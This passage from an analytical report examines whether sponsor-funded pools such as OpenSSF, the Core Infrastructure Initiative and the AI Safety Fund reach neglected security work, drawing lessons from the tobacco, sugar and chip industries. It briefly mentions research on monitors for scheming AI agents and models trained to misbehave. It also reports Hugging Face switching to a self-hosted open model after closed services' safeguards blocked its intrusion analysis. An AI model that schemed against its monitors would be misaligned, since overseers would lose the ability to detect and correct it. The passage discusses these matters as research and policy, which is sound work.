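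Sandler did not claim that the board had acted to stop her. She told Network World, in a report carried by CIO, that the funders had always controlled the foundation and that two seats would have mattered only when the other directors were closely divided. She added that individuals could, in theory, pool $500,000 to buy a Platinum seat. At $99 each, that would take 5,051 people. She thought the main loss was community directors' insight. Data Center Knowledge's *Has the Linux Foundation Really Sold out to VMware?* was also sceptical of the more sinister explanation, noting that the foundation had not entirely excluded non-corporate viewpoints.

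The by-law change did not directly affect security grants, which the Initiative's own steering committee awarded. But it showed that a board dominated by sponsors could remove other people's voting rights without consulting them.

### NVIDIA's alliance moves to a neutral home

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for protecting AI systems. By early August it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that the alliance wanted regulators to treat open models, which anyone can download and run, as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The alliance did not oppose closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service.

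NVIDIA sells chips to companies that run open or closed models, and it gains when more companies build and run their own. Anthropic and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed models, did not join the alliance. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out because he feared people would use open models as weapons, and that he called for mandatory safety testing of all models.

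Soon after the launch, Alan Shimel, who runs the technology publisher Techstrong, praised the alliance in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Needs One Open Home* but objected to how NVIDIA was running it. NVIDIA had announced no public charter, independent board, technical committee or funding model. Shimel argued that the alliance would depend on one company even if all its technology was open, and urged NVIDIA to give the alliance away.

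NVIDIA moved the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, five weeks after the alliance's launch. The Linux Foundation said the alliance would work under its "neutral governance", according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The Linux Foundation (2026) issued a formal press release on 14 September.

Virtualization & Cloud Review's account of the move mentions no change in anyone's votes and lists no seats, dues or voting rule. NVIDIA had not published any of these at the launch either. Being housed at the Linux Foundation does not determine how votes are divided, because funds there write their own charters and can sell seats, as OpenSSF does. NVIDIA may now have one vote among dozens, or it may share control with a few other large sponsors.

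The move could still protect members in another way. The Linux Foundation's by-laws give members no claim on its property, so if NVIDIA has transferred the alliance's name and website, it can't take them back after losing interest or quarrelling with a rival. Other chip makers can also contribute without building up an NVIDIA brand. Mistral was not on the launch list but was a member by September, though it may have joined before the move.

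The Linux Foundation, the new host, had already taken a side on the question that divides NVIDIA from Anthropic. It was a partner in the Open Secure AI Alliance from the first day and published its own statement, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, now carries much the same claim under the Linux Foundation's banner. The foundation may well treat competing members equally, but a researcher who wanted money to study the dangers of open models would have reason to look elsewhere. The website also includes the argument that open models spread competition to chips. NVIDIA has no obvious reason to want that competition, so the message is not simply NVIDIA's.

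The alliance's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) will be a better test of the alliance's independence than where it is based. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would warn those affected and turn repeated failures into recommended safeguards. Reviewers would ask whether a cloud, data or testing company had undermined protections that others relied on, and many of the alliance's members sell such services. If SAFE reports failures in members' products as readily as in those of other companies, that will be good evidence that the members aren't protecting themselves.

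### Four ways to steer a fund

A sponsor with only one vote may still be able to block a grant by threatening to stop paying. Amazon Web Services, for example, gave a fifth of the money pooled in March 2026, and a fund's leaders would be reluctant to lose it. Alpha-Omega's record of unanimous decisions is therefore hard to interpret. Its leaders may have agreed on everything, or they may have dropped any proposal that one of them disliked. Minutes showing that the board refused proposals its reviewers had ranked highly would suggest the second explanation, particularly if those proposals concerned a sponsor's products.

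When a fund makes few grants, bias is hard to detect even with good records. In its 2025 round, the Frontier Model Forum chose 11 of just over 100 proposals for the AI Safety Fund. Suppose there had been exactly 100, that 30 could have embarrassed a sponsor, and that these were as good as the rest. A fair process would fund about three of the 30. It would fund none only 1.5% of the time, so funding none would be suspicious. But it would fund one or none about 10% of the time, so funding just one would be weak evidence either way. The Forum would need to publish records from several rounds before anyone could detect a moderate bias.

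Sponsors have more influence when they choose the topics, because topics are set before anyone applies. The AI Safety Fund's second round covered four subjects, including biosecurity and AI agents. Someone who wanted to study whether chatbots make lonely people more dependent on them would probably not have applied, and so would not appear among the rejected applicants. Outsiders could look for this kind of influence by asking experts with no ties to the sponsors to list the most important topics, then comparing that list with the fund's calls for proposals. A change of topics soon after a sponsor joined or left would be stronger evidence.

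Researchers may also censor themselves without being asked, because a grantee who hopes for another grant can guess which questions the sponsor would not welcome. Sandler told Network World that some companies had stopped supporting the Conservancy because of the VMware case, and that corporate funding had often led other charities "to shy away from important but controversial issues". She was asking individuals for money at the time, so she had a reason to stress this. But the loss of sponsors is still a warning to other non-profits, whether or not the companies intended it.

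Self-censorship leaves almost no documents, so researchers could survey grantees anonymously about which projects they considered and dropped, and why. A better method would be to compare grantees' later publications with those of applicants who narrowly missed a grant. The two groups should have been similar at first, so if only the grantees moved away from subjects that sponsors dislike, the funding probably contributed to the shift.

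Shared work can also serve as product development. When NVIDIA launched its alliance, members' contributions included software they had built for their own purposes. Microsoft offered MDASH, which coordinates several AI models to find software flaws, and IBM and Red Hat offered their repair service, Lightwell. CrowdStrike, a security company, tested similar models with different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. According to Shimel, nearly 80% of the flaws reported with a generic harness were false alarms, compared with about 20% with one designed for security. The finding helps both people defending networks and companies selling security software.

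A sponsor can benefit from work it funds without capturing it. Whether rivals can use the result on equal terms matters more. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave its model file format, Safetensors, to a separate foundation, so competitors can adopt it without depending on Hugging Face. A tool that worked properly only with its maker's paid service would be much harder to defend as shared infrastructure.

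Sponsors' priorities are more likely to be honestly shared, rather than a sign of capture, if people without the sponsors' interests want the same thing. NVIDIA's alliance passes this test on one point. In July 2026, while Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion into its systems, the safeguards on closed AI services reportedly blocked the work because they could not distinguish it from an attack. Hugging Face instead ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Its investigators needed an open model for reasons unrelated to selling chips. The incident supports the alliance's work on open defensive tools, but it is much weaker evidence that governments should regulate open models lightly.

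It also helps to look at decisions where the sponsors' interests differ from the public's, such as whether to study a product that is profitable and possibly harmful. A grant to audit OpenSSL cannot show whose interests a fund serves, because companies and the public both want fewer flaws in it.

### What industry money did to health research

The most thorough review of this question comes from health research. In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and colleagues (2018) searched three large databases for studies of how industry funding affects the choice of research questions, excluding those that looked only at its effect on methods or results. At least two people screened each study, and 36 qualified.

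Nineteen of the 36 studies compared the topics of research with and without industry sponsors, and found that companies tended to favour research on products, processes and activities they could sell. Ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that funding could influence their priorities. The other seven analysed companies' internal documents and found that some industries had promoted whole lines of research because these supported their legal and political positions.

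The comparisons of topics cannot show what caused the difference. A drug company may fund researchers who were already studying drugs, without changing what they study. This would still affect the field if the money let those researchers hire more staff than colleagues who studied diet or exercise. The internal documents are better evidence of intent, but many became public through lawsuits, so they probably come from some of the worst cases.

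An industry can influence a research agenda that it doesn't control. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) examined 319 sugar industry documents from 1959 to 1971, when the US government was planning a programme to reduce tooth decay. The industry could not plausibly deny that sugar damages teeth, so it promoted research on remedies other than eating less sugar, including enzymes to break up dental plaque and a vaccine against decay. The government's first request for proposals incorporated 78% of what the industry had submitted. A working vaccine would have been valuable, and the scientists who studied it need not have been dishonest, but the programme neglected research on getting people to eat less sugar.

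The tobacco industry's research council was closer in form to a modern pooled fund. In January 1954 the main American cigarette companies, all fierce rivals, published a joint advertisement in hundreds of newspapers promising to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They set up a committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay for it. A board of outside scientists reviewed applications. Over the next four decades the council spent hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it on respectable biology that had little to do with whether cigarettes caused cancer.

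The scientific board of the Council for Tobacco Research did not control all the money. In *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program*, Bero and colleagues (1995) used internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to show that the industry's lawyers had helped select "special projects" outside the ordinary review, and that scientific merit had played little part in the choice. The industry used the research for publicity and to draw attention away from the dangers of smoking. The council closed in the late 1990s as part of the settlement of lawsuits against the industry.

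This history bears more closely on AI than on open-source security. The companies that sponsor OpenSSF mostly use the libraries it protects and suffer when those libraries fail, so they have little reason to hide a flaw in OpenSSL for long. They are more likely to favour the code they use themselves. AI developers, like cigarette companies, sell the product whose dangers they pay people to study. A finding that a model is unsafe could delay its release or lead to new regulation.

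The comparison with tobacco has limits too. Cigarette companies denied a danger that their own scientists had recognised, while AI developers openly warn that their models could help people build weapons. The AI Safety Fund has even paid for a test on which these models do worryingly well. AI developers can also make their products safer and keep selling them, whereas cigarette companies had no safe cigarette to offer. AI developers could more plausibly copy the council's habit of paying for good research on one subject while leaving another unfunded. Outside reviewers would not prevent this if they could only choose among proposals on subjects the sponsors had picked.

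### Signs of the same pattern in AI research

Industry has become a significant funder of academic AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The industry-funded share grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. About 12% of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers increasingly cited one another.

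These figures are better evidence of reach than of influence over the agenda. Companies may choose strong research groups that would have been highly cited anyway, and researchers working on similar problems cite one another. The data also end in 2022, before the AI Safety Fund existed. Still, if the best-known work depends on a few companies, their choice of topics will affect what other researchers consider important.

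*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss and colleagues (2025), looks more directly at research topics. They selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025, and compared work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with work from six leading American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to what happens once people are using the models, including bias. There was little research on the use of AI in medicine and finance, or on persuasive and addictive features.

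The AI Safety Fund's grants have a similar emphasis, although the fund pays outsiders, whereas Strauss and colleagues studied papers that companies wrote themselves. Most of the fund's 2025 projects are about measuring risks, and none of their titles mentions addiction, medicine or bias. This could mean that sponsors steer the fund through its choice of topics, but it could also follow from the fund's purpose, which is to address severe risks from the most capable models. A sponsor who sincerely feared a man-made pandemic would put biology first. One way to test these explanations would be to compare the fund's grants with those of a charity or government that worries about the same severe risks but sells no AI.

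*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) comes closer to separating them, because it compares researchers with and without ties to industry. It found that about half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry through past funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these papers did not disclose them. Researchers with such ties were less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features.

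That difference resembles the sugar industry's preference for vaccines over diets. A study of a platform's recommendation system might lead to demands for a different design, while a study of how individual users share false stories doesn't question the platform's design. The comparison does not prove that the money changed what people studied, since platforms may prefer to work with researchers who were already interested in users' behaviour. The result probably applies best to AI research that needs data from inside a company, such as records of how people use a chatbot. It applies less well to a test like SecureBio's, which the company being tested doesn't have to help build.

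### Do sponsors know the risks best?

Sponsors often have information that nobody else has. AI developers can study their models before release and see how people try to misuse them. Large software companies know which open-source libraries their products contain and how attackers target those libraries. The wide use of the AI Safety Fund's virology test is one reason to listen to sponsors, because developers are more likely to run a test that measures something they want to know.

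Shimel defends NVIDIA's alliance partly on similar grounds. He accepts that NVIDIA expects to profit, but argues that open source has often advanced because commercial and public interests aligned, as with Linux. NVIDIA has also contributed money and equipment. It joined the board of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another part of the Linux Foundation, and committed $4 million over three years so that the foundation's projects could test their software on real AI chips. Without a sponsor that makes these chips, the projects would have had to keep using emulators, which are programs that imitate the chips.

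This defence is strongest when the danger comes from someone outside the industry. Every developer wants to stop criminals from misusing its model, so its knowledge and its interests both favour good research. The defence is weaker when the danger comes from a feature that customers pay for. The company still knows the most about the feature, but it also has the most to lose if the research finds that the feature is harmful.

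Before Heartbleed, some companies knew how few developers OpenSSL had, but that didn't lead them to act. When companies set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative afterward, they gave sponsors the votes and asked experts for advice. A fund could use sponsors' knowledge just as well if experts voted and sponsors advised, as long as the sponsors were willing to pay for decisions they didn't control.

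## Does pooled money reach neglected work, and does it add anything?

Pooled funds have paid for neglected work, but mostly after a disaster drew attention to it. The Core Infrastructure Initiative's 2015 census listed xz-utils as a risky project almost nine years before anyone found a backdoor in it. When Log4Shell became public in 2021, an auditor in OpenSSF's working group was already reviewing a different Java logging library.

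It is harder to establish whether the pooled money added to what sponsors would have spent anyway. It probably did in 2014, when companies paid almost nothing for the upkeep of OpenSSL. Since then, open-source sponsors' own budgets have been so much larger than the pools that sponsors could have cut their other spending by the amount they contributed without anyone noticing.

### What the 2015 census caught

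Any project looks neglected once it has failed, so a fairer test is to take a list of needs drawn up beforehand and check which ones a fund went on to support. If a dangerous project was missing from the list, the fund needed better research, but if the project was listed and got nothing, the fund knew enough and spent its money elsewhere.

The Initiative's census is the best such list for open source. Its published spreadsheet ranks 428 packages by risk. *Revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026), an essay by the developer of the package search engine Libraries.io, compares the ranking with what happened later. Expat, a library that reads the XML data format, came first with 13 points. The file-copying program rsync was in row 12, and six flaws in it became public in early 2025, one rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The essay argues that anyone who had put a security engineer on each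 of the top 50 projects "would have caught real things". That is probably true, but engineers who study popular C programs closely usually find flaws, so they might also have found some in 50 projects from the bottom of the list.

Wheeler and Khakimov also shortlisted about 40 worrying projects and marked eight as especially concerning because hardly anyone seemed to be maintaining them. Six of the eight handle compressed files or images: bzip2, gzip, zlib, unzip, libjpeg and libpng. The others were Expat and mod-gnutls, which connects the Apache web server to an encryption library.

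According to the essay, Expat received money from the Initiative because of the census and now has active maintainers. None of the other seven appears among the Initiative's best-documented later grants, several of which went to competing time programs. Giving each of the eight $60,000, the amount GnuPG got, would have cost $480,000, just over a quarter of what the Initiative could expect in a year.

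Another XML library, libxml2, was in row 148 with 8 points. In 2025 its only maintainer announced that he would no longer keep security reports under embargo, because sorting them without pay had become a part-time job. He later stepped down. The essay calls this a failure of follow-through, since the census had identified the right project but the money went elsewhere.

According to the essay, the census also left sudo and polkit out of its 428 entries. These programs control who can act as a Linux machine's administrator, and both contained serious flaws at the time, sudo's dating from 2011 and polkit's from 2009. Better scoring would not have helped, because nobody had entered either program into the spreadsheet.

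### xz and the helpful stranger

Many programs use liblzma, the library that comes with the file compressor xz-utils. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) trace the project to 2005, when a small group including Lasse Collin began work on its predecessor. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan started sending improvements to the project's mailing list. Lins and colleagues knew of nothing malicious in the first contributions. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) describes how the attackers methodically took control of the project to insert a vulnerability.

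From version 5.6.0 onward, xz's release files contained hidden code. During compilation, the build process extracted prebuilt code from a file disguised as test data and used it to alter liblzma. This created a backdoor in sshd, the program that accepts remote logins on Linux servers, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024). jvt.me's *What can we learn about the backdooring of xz/liblzma* (2024) reports that Andres Freund found the backdoor by accident while measuring the speed of the Postgres database. He addressed his warning of 29 March 2024 to people running Debian's test versions and similar systems, so he seems to have caught it before it reached most servers.

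In 2015 Wheeler and Khakimov wrote that a vulnerability in xz "could be very serious" and included xz in their list of about 40 worrying projects. But in the spreadsheet it was in row 254, with 6 points. Their formula gave a project up to five points for a lack of recent contributors, more than for anything else, and xz got none of these because the database they used counted five contributors in the previous year. According to the essay, those five were really one exhausted person.

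A contributor count of one would have given xz four more risk points, for a total of 10, and placed it above libxml2 in the top third of the list. The essay adds that a second active developer would have moved xz further down. This is not quite right, because the formula gave four points for any number of contributors from one to three. But the formula could not distinguish a useful newcomer from an attacker, and a few more contributors of either kind would have made xz look safer.

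In Threatpost's *Census Project Identifies Open Source Tools at Risk*, the Linux Foundation's Emily Ratliff said the Initiative would contact the maintainers of critical projects that were no longer actively developed and ask whether they needed support. The Initiative's announced grants do not include xz, and it is unclear whether anyone contacted xz's maintainer, Collin.

For a project like xz, a fund has to choose the right kind of help as well as the right project. A salary for Collin might have made him less dependent on a stranger's help. A grant to hire a second maintainer could have gone badly wrong, because by 2022 the obvious candidate was Jia Tan. Reproducible Builds, which received the Initiative's largest published grant, would not by itself have exposed the backdoor, since everyone who compiled the tampered release could get the same tampered program. Paying an outsider to compare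 each release with the project's public code would have had a better chance of exposing it.

### Log4j and the library next to it

Log4j records a program's activity, such as who has logged in. One feature let a log message point to code on another computer, and Log4j did not check whether the source was trustworthy. An attacker could type a short string into a search box or a Minecraft chat, and a server that logged the text might fetch and run the attacker's program. A member of Alibaba's security team found the flaw in November 2021, about eight years after it entered the code. Within days of the patch, attackers had tried to exploit the flaw more than 800,000 times in 72 hours, according to Brookings' *How to prioritize the improvement of open-source software security*.

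The 2015 census, a study of the basic parts of Linux, understandably did not include Log4j. Its successor, Census II, was better placed to find it. Frank Nagle and other Harvard researchers worked with the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF to combine data from companies that scan their customers' software. Excluding JavaScript packages from the npm registry, Log4j ranked 38th among packages that developers had chosen directly and 126th among those that came in through other packages. At the Mobilization Plan's price of about $210,000 per audit, auditing the top 38 packages on the first list would have cost about $8 million, and the top 126 on the second about $26 million.

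The final ranking came out in 2022, too late to prevent Log4Shell. Even with an earlier ranking, auditors might have checked the wrong code, because version 1 of Log4j was almost three times as widely used as version 2 in Nagle's data, and only version 2 had the flaw. Popularity is a reasonable guide to how much damage a flaw could do, but it is little help in finding the flaw.

OpenSSF had an earlier hint, because a preliminary report from Census II had put two other Java logging libraries, slf4j and logback, at the top of its list. On 11 December, after the flaw had made the news, Wheeler (2021), in *Proposal*, suggested adding Log4j to OpenSSF's list of critical projects. Derek Zimmer, who ran the audit group OSTIF, replied that his team was already working on a review of slf4j with Google's support, but that logback had no funding. The reviewers had chosen the right area of software but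 started with a related library, since slf4j passes messages to a logging library, which can be Log4j.

Log4j's maintainers had received very little money. The Apache Software Foundation hosted the project but did not pay them, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder. iTnews' *Log4j's project sponsorship skyrockets after critical bug exploitation* reported that the project had only three sponsors before the crisis. Soon afterwards one developer had 58 sponsors, most of them individuals.

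Substantial money arrived 21 months after Log4Shell, from a government. Shiah announced in *Securing the Fundamentals* that Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund would spend €596,160 on three Log4j developers from September 2023 to the end of 2024. Two of them were leaving full-time jobs to do the work. But an earlier offer to the whole team might not have bought much of its time. GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* reports that when Christian Grobmeier, one of the three, could offer his colleagues money, many declined because of taxes or their existing jobs.

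### Why money follows the last disaster

OpenSSF's *Set of Critical Open Source Projects* (2023) made publicity an official reason to pay attention to a project. It combines several sources, including Census II, an automatic "criticality score" and past attacks. The working group reasoned that if an attack on a piece of software made headlines, the software "must be critical enough to attack". The set includes Log4j but not xz, in which Freund discovered a backdoor nine months later. It also omits Expat and libxml2, which the 2015 census had flagged. The group warned that the set was not comprehensive and that omission did not mean a project was unimportant.

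The criticality score was unlikely to help with projects like xz. It gives higher scores to very active projects, and OpenSSF acknowledged that widely used but quiet ones get low scores. It also ranks projects differently from Census II. *Apples and apples?* (Plate, 2022) calculated the score for 1,342 Census II packages and found little overlap between the projects they belong to and the 200 top-scoring projects in each programming language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Census II packages averaged 0.45, and one scored 0.02. Alpha-Omega used both measures as starting points, which makes sense when neither is reliable alone.

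A fund also can't choose projects simply by looking for those with few developers. Nagle reports that in 47 of the 50 most-used packages outside npm, fewer than ten people wrote over 90% of the code added in 2021, so this measure is little help in choosing among them. Reviewers need to know whether those developers are tired, whether anyone pays them and who would take over if they left. To find out, reviewers have to talk to people, which is slower than downloading contributor counts.

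Plate found that only 47 of 1,413 Census II packages were taking part in the Initiative's best-practices badge programme in October 2022, and 12 had earned the badge. The Census II packages' average Scorecard rating, which does not depend on maintainers filling in a form, rose from 4.3 to 5.3 out of 10 in roughly a year. This is encouraging, but Alpha-Omega gave grants to only five organisations in 2022, so its money can explain very little of an improvement across so many projects.

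Funding projects after a disaster can make sense. A major attack shows how many systems depend on a project, and executives who ignored requests for years start responding. But other help also arrives then, as it did at OpenSSL after Heartbleed, so each dollar from the Initiative probably added less than it would have a year earlier. The same dollar would have done more at a project like libxml2 that had not yet made the news. As late as 2025, David Nalley of AWS told Cybersecurity Dive that companies needed to invest in vital projects run by one or two volunteers.

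### The AI Safety Fund and the gaps in research

In September 2024, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study of which AI safety subjects get attention. They grouped 80 papers by research approach, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They then looked for approaches that had few or no papers and that the companies had little incentive to take up later.

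The map identified three neglected areas: multi-agent safety, which studies how many AI systems interact; "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the problem; and safety by design, which means new ways of building AI that would make it safer from the start. The map is more than two years old, but it came out four months before the deadline for biosecurity and cybersecurity proposals in the AI Safety Fund's second round, so it is a fair test of those grants.

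Strauss and colleagues' study of company research, which included papers up to March 2025, adds more recent gaps. The table compares both maps with the titles of the 11 projects the Frontier Model Forum funded in 2025.

| Gap | Who identified it | 2025 grants on the subject, judging by title |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions among many AI systems | Delaney and colleagues | Institute for Decentralized AI; University of Toronto |
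| Models trained to misbehave for study | Delaney and colleagues | None |
| Safety by design | Delaney and colleagues | None |
| Bias and other problems after release | Strauss and colleagues | None |
| Use in medicine and finance | Strauss and colleagues | None |
| Persuasive and addictive features | Strauss and colleagues | None |

The two multi-agent projects are the clearest sign that the fund reached neglected work. If their grants were average, together they received about $950,000. But a project's relevance may not be clear from its title. Apollo may need misbehaving models to test its monitors for scheming agents, and the fund's 2024 round included research on detecting deceptive behaviour.

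The last three gaps lie largely outside the fund's purpose, and the Forum had invited proposals before Strauss and colleagues finished their study. These gaps are therefore better evidence that AI needs other funders than evidence that this fund chose badly.

Maps based on published papers can also be wrong about which work needs funding. A company may do security research and keep it private so that attackers can't learn from it. An approach may have few papers because most researchers think it won't work. A crowded subject can still lack something important. SecureBio's virology test filled such a gap, but a map that only counted papers on biological risk would have classed the work as well covered.

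### When a pool adds nothing

A grant can reach neglected work without raising total spending if sponsors pay for it by cutting something else. In the earlier five-firm example, firm A depends most on the shared software and is the only one funding it, with $8 million. Suppose the firms set up a $5 million pool for the same work. If A kept spending $8 million separately, the total would be $13 million, and A would get back only about 62 cents from its last dollar. A therefore cuts its separate spending to $3 million, and the total stays at $8 million.

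| Pool | A's separate spending | Total | Added by the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | $8 million | – |
| $5 million | $3 million | $8 million | Nothing |
| $8 million | Nothing | $8 million | Nothing |
| $12 million | Nothing | $12 million | $4 million |

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian worked out the general result, which economists call neutrality, in "On the Private Provision of Public Goods" (1986). If money moves among people who are already contributing, and nobody loses more than they were giving, each adjusts their own gift and the total doesn't change.

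In the five-firm example, it doesn't matter who pays for the pool. If firms B to E put up the whole $5 million, A's net gain rises from $8.6 million to $13.6 million and the software is no safer. The other firms are no longer free-riding, but their money only replaces part of what A would have spent. A charity that paid the $5 million would also just be saving A money. In the more general model, money from those who had not been contributing does raise total funding somewhat, because it leaves the main contributor richer. For a company the size of Google, though, a few million dollars would make almost no difference.

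Neutrality fails if the pool is larger than what the contributors would have spent without it, as in the last row of the table, or if it pays for work they would not have funded. A company that would never have audited libxml2 has no libxml2 budget to cut, so a fund that seeks out neglected projects is also more likely to add something. But a firm short of money might still cut an unrelated safety project to pay its dues.

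Companies may not treat the two kinds of spending as interchangeable, either. Membership money may come from a public-relations budget, and the engineers who decide how much code to audit may never hear about it. A firm that wants credit for giving also has a reason to keep giving when others do. These are good reasons to expect some additional spending, but an outsider can confirm it only by seeing the sponsors' budgets.

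A well-run pool can increase protection even while total spending falls. Suppose each pooled dollar buys twice as much as a dollar that firm A spends by itself, because the fund hires better reviewers. A $5 million pool then does work that would take A $10 million. If A stops its separate spending, the firms' total spending falls from $8 million to $5 million, and they get 25% more protection than before.

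### What happened to chipmakers' research

The strongest evidence on whether a consortium replaces its members' own research comes from the computer chip industry. In 1987 fourteen American chipmakers set up Sematech to do joint research on manufacturing, with about $100 million a year from the US government and a similar amount from members. In "High-Tech R&D Subsidies" (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members' research spending with that of other American chip companies before and after Sematech began. They allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected the whole industry in a given year.

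Sematech's members spent about 9% less on research, or roughly $300 million a year less, than the comparison implied they would have otherwise. That reduction was larger than Sematech's annual budget of about $200 million, so total research spending probably fell. Replacing private research with shared research dollar for dollar would not explain such a large reduction.

The fall in members' spending supports the explanation that Sematech mainly let them share results and stop repeating one another's experiments. Irwin and Klenow had also considered that it might mainly commit members to research that helped their rivals too, but then spending should have risen. The fall also suggests that members would have paid for Sematech without a subsidy, since sharing saved them money. They did keep it going after the government stopped paying in 1996.

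The comparison doesn't establish that joining caused the lower spending, because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have had other reasons to spend less. Spending also doesn't measure how much useful research the members did. But the comparison does show that a consortium can be valuable to its members and still be followed by a fall in their own research spending.

The saving from pooling would be welcome if five AI developers each planned to build nearly the same virology test. It would be less welcome for checks that depend on independence, because a second team auditing the same code may find flaws the first missed, and a second test of a dangerous model can expose a mistake in the first. Safety funds should therefore try to stop duplicated preparation, such as writing the same test questions five times, but keep some duplicated checking.

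### The funds beside their sponsors' own budgets

The Core Infrastructure Initiative has the best claim to have added something, because much of its spending on neglected work at OpenSSL was additional. The companies that pledged $1.8 million a year had been spending almost nothing on OpenSSL's upkeep, so they had little existing support to cut. Some of the Initiative's other grants may have replaced gifts from elsewhere. Other donors gave to GnuPG soon after the Initiative did, so its developer, Werner Koch, would probably have been funded anyway. The Initiative also made poor use of its own census.

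OpenSSF's starting point was much higher. In an informal poll that the Linux Foundation reported in May 2022, stakeholders said they were already spending over $110 million and employing nearly a hundred full-time security staff. The foundation did not say whether the $110 million was for one year. At $300,000 each, a hundred people would cost $30 million a year, so either the rest went to other things or the figure covers a longer period. Intel said it had invested over $250 million in five years, an average of over $50 million a year. If the poll covered a single year and counted Intel's spending the same way, Intel accounted for almost half the total.

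Even with these doubts, the sponsors' own spending is far larger than the pool. Alpha-Omega's $5.8 million in grants for 2025 equals about 5% of the $110 million. The Linux Foundation promised that the Mobilization Plan would add to this spending but gave no way to check. Google counted its contribution to OpenSSF towards its earlier pledge to the White House, which suggests that at least part of the pool had already been promised.

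If sponsors' own spending fell, that would not prove the pool caused it, since companies also moved security staff to AI for reasons unrelated to OpenSSF. Moving twenty engineers at $300,000 each would remove $6 million a year from the field, more than Alpha-Omega granted in 2025. A useful comparison would therefore need several years of spending data from each sponsor and from similar companies that never joined.

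The evidence from grant recipients is more favourable. Alpha-Omega probably paid for work that would otherwise have waited, for example at the Rust Foundation, which had relied on part-time volunteers for security. But most recipients already had managers and a payroll, so they were not the most neglected projects. The Omega part of the programme, which was meant for smaller projects, achieved much less. There is no good evidence that OpenSSF as a whole has raised its sponsors' total spending on security.

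The AI Safety Fund is the hardest case for judging whether pooled money adds to existing safety spending. The Forum's announcements of the fund give no figures for what Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI spend on their own safety work. The fund's grants are also small. At $300,000 per researcher per year, $9.2 million would pay for about 31 years of one person's work, and less at the salaries that leading AI laboratories offer. The four companies could cut that much from their own research without noticeably changing their plans.

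Without the fund, the companies might also have spent money to keep their 2023 promise to the White House in some other way, and the fund's philanthropic donors might have given their share to other AI safety projects. The virology test is the most likely example of work that the pool added, because a company that paid for it alone would have been helping its competitors. Yet OpenAI later worked directly with SecureBio, so a developer might eventually have commissioned a similar test. In that case, the fund's contribution was to make one available sooner and to more companies. The fund has paid for some neglected work, most clearly on the risks from many interacting AI systems, but its sponsors have not published the budgets that would show whether they spent more on safety as a result.

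## Which funding designs avoid these failures?

The consortia for open-source security and AI safety let companies decide most of what the money buys, and they depend on those companies to keep paying after a crisis has passed. Other industries and some governments have tried different rules. An air-pollution institute provides the best evidence that a fund can take an industry's money and still publish findings that hurt that industry, and the American nuclear industry has the best example of a safety body that every operator joins. Both work alongside a powerful regulator. New payment rules could raise more money, but they don't determine who decides how to spend it.

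### Industry money, independent scientists

In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry wanted research on exhaust fumes that both could trust. In 1980 they founded the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit that funds studies of air pollution. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 24 vehicle and engine makers that shared the cost with EPA. EPA gave HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year, according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018). HEI's *HEI Sponsors* says funding from the two sides is typically balanced, so the manufacturers probably paid a similar amount.

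The head of EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). According to HEI slides, the board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors for approval. The Research Committee chooses all the studies by competition. A separate Review Committee examines the results and writes a commentary. HEI publishes the commentary with the results, whether positive or negative.

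A car maker that wanted to block a study would therefore need EPA to accept a sympathetic board, and that board would have to appoint sympathetic scientists. If a damaging study went ahead anyway, the company could not stop the results from being published. The scientists who choose a study don't review it, so they can't shield a poor choice from criticism.

HEI's hardest test concerned a Harvard study that followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* reported a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%). EPA relied on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Critics in industry and Congress demanded the raw data, and HEI arranged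 for outsiders to reanalyse both studies.

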